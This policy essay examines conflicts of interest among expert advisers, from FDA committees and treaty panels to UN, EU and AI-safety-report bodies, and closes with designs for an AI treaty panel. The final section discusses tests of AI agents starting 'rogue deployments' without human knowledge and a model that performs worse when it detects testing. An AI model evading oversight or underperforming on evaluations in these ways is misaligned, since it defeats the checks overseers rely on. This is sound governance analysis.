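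Researchers could separate the effect of payment from that of existing opinions by following the same experts over time. If an expert's votes shift after a company hires her, her long-held opinions cannot explain the change, although the company may have hired her because her opinions were already moving in its favor. Mergers would help rule this out, because when one drug maker buys another, the second firm's consultants acquire a tie to the buyer's products that has nothing to do with their opinion of those products. If they then shifted in favor of the buyer's drugs more than similar experts did, payment would be the likely reason.

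An experiment could give experts identical trial results and vary the maker's name at random, sometimes using a company they work for. This would isolate the effect of loyalty to a client, but the drug would have to be fictitious because specialists might recognise a real one, so no client would have money at stake. Nejstgaard and colleagues recommend comparing matched documents, such as guidelines on the same question. That would remove differences between drugs, but companies could still have chosen experts who were already sympathetic to them.

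Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, used a statistical model of voting to estimate each FDA adviser's skill separately from the bias associated with financial ties. Advisers with ties were more likely to vote for a drug, but they were also more skilled, and they published more and won more public research grants. In the model, removing the ties changed their voting only slightly. The study cannot show whether payment or earlier opinion caused the bias, but unlike the simpler comparisons, it takes into account that a vote for a drug may be correct.

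### What declarations leave out

Most of this research can count only the ties that experts disclose. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reports in *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) that the FDA relies on committee members' own disclosure forms and checks no other source. FDA officials consider other sources unreliable or not directly relevant. One such source is Open Payments, a public database in which drug and device companies report what they pay American doctors.

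Audits of treatment guidelines suggest that checking would be worthwhile, though the results vary:

- In *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines*, researchers found conflicts for 135 of the 254 authors of 45 Danish guidelines. Only one guideline contained a statement about conflicts, so the fault may lie more with publishers who never asked than with authors who lied.
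- Six of the 30 people who chaired American eye-care guidelines had declared a tie, but 21 appeared in Open Payments, according to *Financial Disclosures Reported by Industry Among Authors*. Their totals ranged from about $62 to almost $80,000, and few people would call $62 a serious conflict.
- Authors of the American diabetes guidelines did much better. In *Evaluation of Financial Conflicts of Interest and Quality of Evidence*, only one had failed to report a tie from the previous year. Over three years, however, more than half had received industry money, compared with 32% over one.

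The diabetes audit supports the longer reporting period that IPEN wants for the chemicals panel, and so does evidence from FDA committees. Hayes reports in *Financial Conflicts of Interest at FDA Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* that few members had active conflicts after Congress tightened the rules in 2007, but at least one voting member had a past financial tie at 27% of 385 meetings.

Undeclared interests are not always important. Edmondson, Patrick and colleagues (2025), in *Brief report of a pilot test of an audit tool*, checked the declarations of 48 people who worked on a British COVID-19 guideline against public sources. Seven of the undeclared interests (3%) would have led to exclusion from decisions, and all seven concerned academic publications, not payments.

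No published audit seems to have compared declarations at an international body with payment records. The nearest equivalent, *Reporting of declarations and conflicts of interest in WHO guidelines*, covers 176 guidelines. WHO reported outside contributors' declarations in 89% of them, and in 79% of those with a conflict, it explained how it had handled the conflict. The researchers counted what WHO had published but did not check whether it was complete.

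In July 2023, a joint WHO and FAO committee on food additives kept its safety limit for the sweetener aspartame. *Did a Coca-Cola front group sway a WHO review of aspartame?*, by the campaign group US Right to Know, counted at least six of the 13 members with ties to ILSI, the industry-funded institute from the glyphosate dispute. WHO replied, according to Just Drinks' *WHO defends aspartame panel allegedly linked to Coca-Cola affiliated group*, that its conflict-of-interest form covers four years and that the experts had not worked with ILSI for more than ten years. Both statements can be true, since US Right to Know counted ties of any age.

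Forms can also miss money that goes to an expert's organisation instead of the expert. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 FDA meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in a group that took drug company money, and at 11% the sponsor itself was a donor. The representatives often did not disclose these ties at the meeting. The ties belong in a section of the FDA's form titled "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2% of the form. Kanter and Mankowitz did not measure whether the ties affected votes.

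### What exclusion costs

Lisa Rosenbaum, a cardiologist, argued in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2015 that strict conflict rules deprive medicine of expertise and rest on thin evidence. Three former senior editors of the journal, Robert Steinbrook, Jerome Kassirer and Marcia Angell, replied in the BMJ that readers cannot easily tell whether an author's interest has affected her judgement. Judges with a financial stake in a case are expected to step aside for the same reason, even without proof that they would rule unfairly.

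Rosenbaum was right that the evidence of influence is thin, and it was still thin five years later, when Nejstgaard and colleagues rated its certainty as low or very low. But her opponents were asking who should bear the risk while the influence is uncertain. Their case does not depend on the size of the measured effect, and better statistics would only partly answer their question.

Her claim about lost expertise has some support. In 2007 Congress capped the number of waivers that let FDA advisers with conflicts take part, and the cap tightened every year until Congress abolished it in 2012. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that the average adviser's expertise fell sharply after the law and that votes for approval rose. The rise is the opposite of what we would expect if conflicts had been causing lax approvals. One possible reason for it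 is that less experienced members are slower to spot flaws in a trial.

This is the best available evidence on the harm from excluding experts with conflicts, but it comes from one rule change at one agency. The FDA also tightened its own criteria in 2008, and the drugs under review differ from year to year, so a before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the cap's effect. A more convincing test would compare committees that had relied heavily on waivers with committees that had rarely used them.

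Excluding experts with conflicts is probably harder in some fields than in others. In Lurie and colleagues' data, experts declared conflicts in 10% of appearances on the reproductive health committee and 51% on the anaesthetics committee. The rate was 20% or lower on seven of the 16 committees, which Lurie and colleagues took as a sign that the FDA could find experts without conflicts if it tried. Such experts may also have been easier to find in those seven fields. Losing a member can leave an embarrassing gap. A meeting on the heart risks of the diabetes drug muraglitazar had no cardiologist, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict.

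According to GAO, conflicts led to only 15 recusals from 496 invitations (3%) to meetings of the FDA committees that review opioids between June 2018 and May 2025. On the cancer drugs committee, they led to 57 recusals from 673 invitations (8%) over a slightly shorter period, and the FDA granted 24 waivers to keep people it needed. These figures exclude experts the FDA never invited because it knew about their clients, and experts who did not want to fill in the disclosure form.

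### From drug committees to treaty panels

The voting members of FDA advisory committees are mostly doctors and researchers, and those who declare company ties usually do consulting work or own shares. The committees' industry representatives cannot vote, so these studies don't directly measure the effect of being a full-time company employee, as some members of the ozone treaty's technical committees are. An employee depends on one company for her whole income. If ties to a single company matter more than ties to several, as Pham-Kanter's results suggest, the effect could well be larger for an employee than for a consultant.

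Exclusive ties are also likely to be more common in treaty work. A cancer specialist can advise ten drug makers, but only a few companies may make a given fumigant or refrigerant, and an expert who knows one of them well will often have worked only there. A declaration form could at least include a question about ties to competitors.

The influence of a member with a conflict of interest is harder to see when a panel decides by consensus. On an FDA committee she has one vote, which a researcher can subtract from the tally. On a treaty panel she may draft the paragraph that everyone else accepts, or hold out until the others soften it. The small effects found in the voting studies are therefore poor evidence that a conflicted member would have little effect on a treaty panel.

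Excluding experts may harm a treaty panel more than it harms the FDA, which can appoint a temporary member for a single meeting. On the Stockholm committee, each seat belongs to a region and a government must nominate each expert, so a replacement may know less about the chemical or may not arrive in time. Governments, like companies, can also choose experts who already agree with them, so an expert with no company ties may still have been chosen for her views.

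Treaty panels could collect better evidence about themselves with little effort. Before a discussion, each member could send the secretariat a short written judgement, for example on whether a crop can be grown without methyl bromide. The secretariat could later compare these judgements with the members' declarations, the agreed text and, after five years, what growers did. It would then know whether members with company ties were wrong more often, which the FDA's vote counts cannot show.

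## Company employees on international AI advisory bodies since 2023

Private companies produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Engineers with first-hand knowledge of how the newest models behave have therefore nearly always gained it at a company that sells them. International bodies that advise on AI have handled this very differently. One had a Google executive as co-chair, another lets companies comment on drafts, and the EU tries to exclude anyone who depends on an AI company.

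### From co-chair to reviewer

UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023 to advise him on how countries should govern AI together. The UN's *FAQ* describes it as temporary and policy-oriented. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in 2024, proposed a permanent scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance.

The 39 members of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI served in a personal capacity and included staff of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, was one of the two co-chairs. Another member, Jaan Tallinn, would not be counted as a company employee, but he had led an early funding round for the AI developer Anthropic.

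These members had an interest in the outcome even though the body regulated nobody. It considered whether the world needed an international AI agency with enforcement powers, and decided not to recommend one for the time being. Many governments would have opposed such an agency anyway, so the decision is poor evidence of company influence. But a reader would still want to know what each member stood to gain from a decision like this.

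The International AI Safety Report keeps companies further from the text. Governments at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain asked for this regular review of the science on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to make it safe. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report. Over 100 experts contributed and had full discretion over the content, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel. Many nominees are officials, such as a director general in Türkiye's technology ministry, according to the British government's list, *International scientific report on advanced AI safety expert advisory panel members*.

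Staff from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft commented on drafts of the first full International AI Safety Report before it was published in January 2025. A company reviewer can warn the writers that a test result is out of date, but cannot require them to include a sentence. This arrangement has the same weakness as the use of observers on chemicals panels. If a reviewer says that an unpublished experiment contradicts the draft, the writers must either take the company's word or ignore what may be the best evidence available.

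### The EU's test of independence

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, provides for a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. According to the call for experts (European Commission, 2025), the panel's tasks include advising on which of these models pose "systemic risk". Developers of such models have extra legal duties, including testing them for serious dangers, so the panel's advice can impose costs on a particular company. In this respect, the panel resembles the Stockholm Convention's review committee more than the IPCC.

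In its regulation setting up an expert panel under the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) requires members to be "independent from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models". It can appoint up to 60 experts. Under Article 68 of the Act, each expert must draw up a public declaration of interests, and the AI Office must have procedures to prevent and manage conflicts. The Commission can also demand documents from developers, so it can get facts from them without giving them a seat on the panel.

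The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, doubts that this is enough. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* argues that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics, which makes it impossible to manage conflicts on such a panel. It also argues that being strict is in the Commission's own interest, because a company can challenge a decision in court if the experts behind it were not impartial. ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) asked the Commission to avoid even the appearance of a conflict.

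The point about academics is a good one, because a professor whose laboratory runs on a grant from an AI company may depend on that company as much as an employee does, even though her university is not an AI provider. The strictness of the EU rule in practice will depend on whether the AI Office treats such a grant as a loss of independence. However, ICCL's argument would leave very few people to appoint if it were applied in full.

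### How the UN's disclosure rule changed

The UN's advisers had proposed a permanent body, which is now the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 unpaid members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI and publish a report each year. Like the IPCC, the panel may not prescribe policy.

The disclosure rule for candidates changed twice while governments negotiated the panel's founding resolution. The first draft, from March 2025, requires candidates to disclose any financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality. The June text, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, only "encourages" them to disclose conflicts, though it covers "actual, potential and perceived" ones. The 17 July draft "requires"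 disclosure again but omits those three adjectives. In July, negotiators also added a limit of two members per affiliation and a condition that donors' contributions be public.

The General Assembly adopted the resolution as 79/325 on 26 August 2025. The final text, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), keeps the July wording with small changes. Candidates must disclose "all conflicts of interest" with their nomination and, if appointed, throughout their term.

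The return to "requires" was an improvement, but the final rule is still weaker than the March draft in one respect. Under the March draft, candidates would have had to disclose their *interests*, and someone else could have decided which of them were conflicts. The final rule requires them to disclose *conflicts*, so a researcher who owns shares in her employer and sincerely believes that they do not affect her judgement could conclude that she has nothing to report. UN staff can ask broader questions on their own forms, but the resolution does not oblige them to.

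It also leaves out most of what the older bodies have learned to include. It does not provide for recusal, name a committee to review disclosures or require anyone to publish them. The panel may consult outside experts informally, and those experts need not disclose anything. A lab employee who cannot get a seat could therefore advise the panel without declaring her job, unless the panel asks.

Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments widely agreed the panel needed protection from big technology companies but disagreed about its independence from governments. He says developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel worked, while richer countries opposed any channel for political influence. Unable to agree on detailed rules, the governments adopted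 a vague resolution and left the panel's own leaders to write its procedures. At the IPCC, by contrast, the member governments adopted the conflict-of-interest policy.

### The case for including companies

Business groups asked for a larger role than they got. In its response to the March draft, the International Chamber of Commerce argued that many breakthroughs in AI come from the private sector, so the panel needed the views of scientists who work there. It asked for "equitable representation" of all sectors in the working groups. It also welcomed the disclosure of interests and the rule that members serve in a personal capacity.

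These requests are somewhat inconsistent, because a member who serves in a personal capacity does not represent a sector. The claim about expertise is stronger, because a university researcher can test a model after its release but seldom sees how a company trained it or which safety tests it failed during development.

The ICC also wanted the text to state that the panel would only summarise existing knowledge. The resolution confines the panel to existing research, as the IPCC's mandate does for climate. This limit favours companies more in AI than in climate science, because AI companies decide which of their own results to publish, while climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission.

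The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group at Oxford, suggested allowing at most three experts with industry ties in each working group and creating a separate advisory council for companies. The resolution includes neither idea. It allows at most two members per affiliation, which stops one company from dominating the panel, but twenty companies with two employees each could in theory fill all 40 seats.

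### Seven company posts out of forty

The United Nations' *Panel Members* page listed 40 members in September 2026, seven of whom (17.5%) held posts in companies. The page gives their current jobs, which may differ from those they held when the General Assembly appointed them in February.

Four of the panel's seven industry members work for large American technology companies. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce. Oweke also counted four. The other three industry members are Andrei Neznamov of the Russian bank Sberbank, Román Orús, a co-founder of Multiverse Computing, and Awa Bousso Dramé, who runs CoastGIS. OpenAI and Anthropic have no employees on the panel.

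The count depends on the definition of a company post. It excludes the co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist who co-founded the news company Rappler, and several professors with side businesses. For example, Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria co-founded the start-up Lelapa AI and holds a chair named after the bank Absa. Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud but now directs a Chinese research laboratory.

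The number is also a poor measure of how serious the conflicts are. A finding that AI agents need stricter testing before sale could matter a good deal to Salesforce, which sells them, but would hardly affect Dramé's firm. Savarese's job at Salesforce therefore deserves a closer look when the panel discusses agents, though Dramé's job probably does not.

If the UN applied the EU's test, most of the seven would have to leave. Marivate might also have to leave because of his start-up. The test could even exclude Leslie Teo, who leads the development of an open language model at AI Singapore, a national programme, because the AI Act's definition of a provider includes public bodies. Losing these members would be hard to justify for a panel that classifies no models and imposes no duties. Recusing members from particular passages would protect the report without removing them from the panel.

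The UN cannot easily argue that it had no other candidates. More than 2,600 people applied, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN's digital technologies office reviewed them, according to Guterres in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Many applicants must have had suitable expertise and no company job, but it is much less likely that many had inside experience of a frontier lab.

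In July 2026 the UN and the ITU convened the AI for Good Global Commission, another UN forum where executives can speak openly for their companies. Its members include the head of Amazon and a co-founder of Anthropic, Common Dreams reported, citing Axios. Salesforce's chief executive co-chairs it with Rwanda's president. Separating company spokespeople from scientific advisers is sensible, but Salesforce now has someone on both the commission and the scientific panel, so panel members should at least declare any work they do for the commission.

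### Ukraine's objection

The General Assembly appointed the AI panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the United States voted against because it considered the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained and objected to the expert whom Russia had nominated. Its representative said that this person had close links to Russian institutions, including a post managing a leading state-owned bank, which raised "serious concerns regarding a potential conflict of interest".

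Neznamov is the only Russian on the panel. He is Sberbank's managing director for human-centric AI, not its head, so his job is narrower than the objection suggests. He also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Ukraine is at war with Russia and would probably have objected to most Russian nominees, but anyone can verify the ties.

The interests of the panel member from Sberbank are also hard to classify. Sberbank develops AI models, so he has a commercial interest in what the panel writes about them, and because the Russian state controls Sberbank, he has a government's interest as well. A conflict-of-interest committee could have considered both and perhaps kept him from working on certain subjects, but the General Assembly could only vote on the whole list of 40 candidates.

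At the same meeting, Britain urged the new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish these procedures.

### What the first report left out

The panel met for the first time on 3 March 2026, elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs, and published its preliminary report four months later. A page on independence states that each member has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. Like TEAP's similar promise, this does not address the influence of an employer whose interests a member might favour without being instructed to. The report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amount each gave. It contains no declarations of interest by members.

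A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden criticised these omissions in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They call for published declarations from every member and a standing committee with rules on recusal, similar to the IPCC's but more open. They also want donors to pay into a common pool, so that nobody can link one government's money to a particular piece of work. They add that the missing information is not evidence of capture.

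Virginia Dignum sat on the earlier UN advisory body, which recommended creating the panel. The article discloses this and its authors' grants from the EU and the Wallenberg Foundation. Its publisher, Tech Policy Press, discloses that it too has received money from the Omidyar Network. Readers therefore know more about the critics' interests than about the panel members' interests.

Tucker and colleagues also suspect that the panel's membership affected its choice of subjects. They argue that the report puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and gives less space to the harms of existing systems, which matches the research interests of some prominent members. They do not question these members' integrity. Most conflict policies would treat such interests as bias, which a panel should balance. The panel has not explained how it ranked its subjects, so outsiders cannot judge whether it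 did this. The critics have their own research interests, in responsible AI and policy, and would presumably have ranked the subjects differently.

### Evidence from the developers

The panel warns that AI companies largely design the safety tests that others use to judge them, and that government experts mostly receive the data developers choose to share. Tucker and colleagues reply that the panel's own account of what AI can do relies heavily on the same kind of evidence. They cite its benchmark scores and its estimate of how quickly AI agents are learning to complete longer tasks.

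The phrase "developer-produced and developer-adjacent" covers sources of very different quality. The panel took its main chart of benchmark scores from Epoch AI, a research organisation that does not sell models. But one of the chart's three benchmarks is FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI created with money from OpenAI. The chart does not mention this funding, which a reader would want to know about even though it does not make the scores wrong.

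The dependence is clearer in the section on dangerous cyber capabilities. According to *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, the panel's claims about Anthropic's model Mythos rest on two Anthropic web pages and a post by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The Mozilla post is better evidence than the blogger allows. Mozilla's engineers had to repair the flaws that the model found in Firefox, so they were well placed to know whether the flaws were real. In this respect, Mozilla is closer to the companies that used CFCs than to those that made them. However, Mozilla could only report on its own software, and it relied on Anthropic for early access to the model.

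Members' employers also appear in the report. A box on open models calls Meta's Llama "powerful" and mentions Google's Gemma and Sberbank's GigaChat, citing Sberbank's own blog for GigaChat. Elsewhere the panel lists AI Journey, a conference organised by Sberbank, among the places where developers, governments and scientists already meet. Any history of open models would include Llama, and there is no sign that Nickel, Barral or Neznamov wrote these passages. But the panel has not disclosed who did, or whether any members recused themselves. The ozone treaty's rules would at least have required members to declare such ties publicly.

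Members also cite their own research. Anna Korhonen, a panel member at Cambridge, co-wrote the paper cited for the estimate that over 1,000 languages are ready for inclusion in AI systems. The US academy's rule would allow this because her paper is one of several hundred sources, but someone else should decide how much weight it gets.

The panel should accept some evidence from developers, because often only the developer has tested a new model thoroughly before its release. It could mark each important result as coming from the developer, from an outside group that the developer paid or gave special access, or from researchers with no such tie. Readers could then see which claims no independent researcher had checked.

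### The bodies compared

Public information about the first two bodies' handling of interests is thin, so the table leaves several of their entries open.

| | UN advisory body (2023–24) | International AI Safety Report | EU scientific panel | UN scientific panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company employees | Full members, including a co-chair | Reviewers of drafts | Excluded if they work for an AI provider | 7 of 40 members |
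| Disclosure of interests | Unclear | Unclear | Required | Required, for "conflicts" |
| Publication of declarations | Unclear | Unclear | Required | Not required |
| Who reviews them | Unclear | Unclear | AI Office | Nobody named |
| Recusal | Unclear | Unclear | AI Office must manage conflicts | No rule in the resolution |

The UN panel's members have stronger reasons than most of their critics to want clear rules. Barral and Nickel cannot show that they did not work on a passage about their employers' models if no procedure exists for recording recusals.

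Byline Times (2026) reported in September 2026 that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the outlet revealed the panel's ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties are less direct than a job at a lab, and the resolution gives no guidance on whether they count as conflicts. As of early December 2026, the panel does not appear to have published its members' declarations or a procedure for handling conflicts.

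Governments let the panel set its own working methods, so its members could agree at any time, without outside permission, to publish their declarations of interest and record who steps aside from which matters. If they do not, the General Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms of reference at a review in its 2027–28 session.

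## How an AI treaty panel could use frontier-lab expertise

No AI treaty has a technical panel, so the only ways to judge how such a panel should treat experts from frontier labs (the companies that develop the most capable AI models) are to compare possible designs and look for evidence from related arrangements.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would limit how much computing power developers may use to train a model and let its technical body change the limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the EU's AI Act, an American executive order and a Californian bill as precedents for letting an agency revise such thresholds, though only the EU law is in force. A panel that can change a limit itself needs stricter conflict-of-interest rules than one that only advises, because no government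 reviews a biased finding before it takes effect.

### What makes AI harder than ozone

The ozone panel could consult the many companies that used a chemical without producing it, but very few companies train frontier models, and a rule about those models binds all of them. A refrigeration expert who is recused from one topic can still work on many others, but an engineer from a frontier lab would have a stake in almost everything on an AI panel's agenda.

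Anyone could also buy a CFC substitute and try it, but outsiders can test an unreleased model only if the lab lets them. Once the lab has released the model, advice on whether to release it comes too late.

Labs pay many of their staff partly in shares. Suppose an engineer owns $1.2 million of shares in her employer. Experts declare shares worth more than $5,000 on WHO's form, and her holding is 240 times that threshold. If the share price moves by 5%, she gains or loses $60,000.

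One recommendation would rarely move the price that much, and she is only one member. If a new rule would cut the price by 5% and she could lower its chance of adoption by ten percentage points, opposing it would be worth $6,000 to her on average, similar to some of the consulting fees that WHO's flu advisers declared in 2010. A professor with $200,000 in an index fund that holds 2% of its money in the same company would gain or lose only $200 from the 5% move. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction for auditors of AI companies in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but only require them to disclose indirect interests.

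Choosing experts from outside the labs does not remove conflicts of interest. Industry pays for much of AI research, as Oweke points out. Developers also decide who gets access to their models, and researchers who probe a model risk losing that access or facing legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier-lab employees, but it still relies on the companies for access to their models and free use of them.

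METR has been unusually open about how its need for access to companies' models affected what it wrote, even though no money changed hands. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models. METR allowed each company to withdraw silently before approving any disclosures, and it objected to relatively few redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR said its work depends on good relations with the companies, but it stands by its conclusions.

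A home government that regards a lab as a national asset might also nominate experts who share that view. Brundage and colleagues note that export controls may stop foreign nationals from seeing some information, so the government could even keep from the panel what the lab was willing to share.

### One test and three candidates

Suppose a treaty requires labs to run every test listed in an annex before releasing a model. A government proposes adding a test of whether a model can start a "rogue deployment", METR's term for AI agents that run without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the labs' internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in early 2026, but not robust ones. The panel must advise the parties on whether the test works and how long it would delay a release.

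The panel has three candidates for this work. The engineer runs safety tests at a frontier lab and owns the 10,000 shares. An academic has designed similar tests, and a grant from the same lab pays two of his doctoral students. An evaluator works for a non-profit that takes no money from labs but needs access to their models to do its job.

Unlike the others, the engineer knows that her lab has tried a version of the test on an unreleased model, and that the model did much worse when it could tell it was being tested. This problem is realistic, since Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier work with OpenAI that showed how awareness of evaluation affects models' behaviour.

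The lab could truthfully tell the panel that the test is unreliable but omit that the model was more capable than its score suggested. The panel might then drop the test, whereas the full result would give it a reason to make the test harder for models to recognise.

The table shows how four designs would deal with this result. In each of them the panel recommends and the parties decide.

| Design | What the panel learns | Who writes the advice | What the lab can block |
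| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members declare interests and step aside | What the engineer's employer lets her reveal | Members without a conflict | Its unpublished data |
| Labs are witnesses | Answers to the questions it thinks to ask | Members without lab ties | Answers, unless the law requires them |
| Treaty or state staff test the models | The full result, if they have legal access | Staff write up the evidence; members without lab ties write the advice | Little, though its home government can block a lot |
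| Outside assessors work inside labs | The assessors' conclusion, perhaps without the evidence | Assessors write the findings; members write the advice | On 2026 terms, some access and much of the published evidence |

### Members who declare and step aside

If the panel worked like the ozone treaty's, all three candidates could join. They would publish their declarations and step aside from work that affected their interests.

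The engineer could not help write the advice on the test, because her employer would have to run that test. She could answer questions, but she probably owes her employer secrecy about unreleased models, and joining the panel would not change that. Moving her to other work would hardly help, since every test in the annex binds her employer. Her lab would see the drafts early, and the panel would get little in return.

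The academic is a harder case. He earns nothing from the grant himself, so he might have no conflict on a strict reading of the IPCC's policy, but his students could lose their funding. The panel could ask how much of his group's budget comes from labs. Financial auditors use a similar measure, and Brundage and colleagues cite thresholds of 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees from one client. An AI panel should add up the money from all frontier labs, because the annex binds them all. An academic who gets 8% of his group's budget from each of three labs would fall below a 15% threshold for any single lab, even though the three together provide 24%.

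An evaluator may depend on a lab for access to its models yet have no shares or grants to declare. Existing disclosure forms do not clearly cover access, so an AI panel would need a separate heading for it. Members should state which labs give them or their employers early access to models or free computing, and how quickly each lab could withdraw them. This dependence need not exclude an evaluator from the panel, but someone else should draft any passage that a lab might punish the evaluator for writing.

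### Labs as witnesses

The panel could instead exclude lab employees from membership but still question them. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) describes the industry council that Oxford researchers wanted for the UN's panel. The council would have met at least three times a year and commented on the draft by the main committee of independent experts. It could have added a footnote if its members agreed unanimously.

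The proposal would bar current employees of companies or governments from the main committee, but not former employees. The engineer would therefore qualify as soon as she resigned, and the panel would need a separate rule about any shares she kept.

The engineer's usefulness as a witness would depend on what the panel asks. If a member asks whether the test is reliable, she can answer "no" and say nothing more. The panel would do better to ask the lab in writing for the results of every version of the test it has run on any model, released or not, because an answer that left some out would then be false. The panel should also choose the witness, since the lab might otherwise send someone who has never seen the result.

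A lab could refuse to answer. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company denies them access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. An AI panel could likewise assume that the lab's models can start a rogue deployment until the lab shows otherwise. This would put pressure on a lab that wants to sell its models in the treaty's member states. But it would not help the panel improve the test, because the lab's refusal would suggest a problem without revealing what it was.

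If the panel questions several labs separately, a lab that tells a half-truth takes a greater risk, because a rival may have found the same flaw and reported it. But the labs may all prefer a cheap, easy test. The panel should therefore also hear from banks, hospitals and other companies that run AI agents on their own systems, because they, like the companies that used CFCs, have less to defend than the labs do.

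### Treaty staff with no shares

A treaty body could hire its own engineers, or borrow them from governments, to test the models. These engineers would need a legal right of access. The European Commission already has some power to examine general-purpose models under the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, describes draft EU rules under which this power covers model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and every level of access that a company gives its own employees.

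With similar powers, treaty staff could run the test on the unreleased model and find the problem themselves. The lab could correct factual errors in the staff's report but not remove the finding.

The engineer would be a valuable recruit if she first sold her shares. Selling is simple if the shares trade on a stock exchange, but Brundage and colleagues warn that former staff of private companies may not be able to sell at short notice. A blind trust, in which a trustee manages her investments without consulting her, would not help until the trustee had sold the shares, because she would know the trust held them. Leaving her employer would also cost her any shares she had not yet earned. If it had promised her another 10,000 over four years, she would lose $1.2 million at the same price, which a public employer could hardly make up.

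A waiting period between leaving a lab and assessing its models would weaken an expert's loyalty to her old colleagues, but her knowledge would also go out of date. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. At that pace, she would fall about as far behind in one year away as she would have in two years during the earlier period.

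For audits, Brundage and colleagues suggest that if a long waiting period would exclude too many people, recent lab employees could do a narrow technical job under a lead auditor who has no such ties. The treaty body could let a former lab engineer help design a test immediately while others ran it on her former employer's models. She should also have to wait before returning to a lab, because a tester who hopes for a job there has a reason to be lenient.

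Governments could lend staff more quickly than a new treaty body could recruit them. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, already works with Anthropic on the safety and security of Anthropic's models. But a national institute might want its own country's lab to pass. Two institutes could test each model independently, with at least one from a country without a frontier lab. The treaty would have to require the lab's home government to admit the foreign team and exempt it from export controls.

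### Assessors inside the labs

This is the only one of the four designs with direct evidence from frontier labs, which began letting outside assessors work on their premises in late 2026. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to "embedding" independent evaluators, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), although no treaty or law required them to.

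Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff use company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports, but it can require the team to remove some information.

The first major report under this arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much that power matters. METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Anthropic said the missing details could help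 other developers move faster.

That is a reasonable ground for keeping details from the public, but Anthropic also kept them from a legislature. A British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions on 27 November. In a reply dated 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland declined to supply the full report and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). A treaty panel without legal powers would be in the same position as that committee.

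OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The protocols also cover conflict-of-interest disclosures and "cool off periods".

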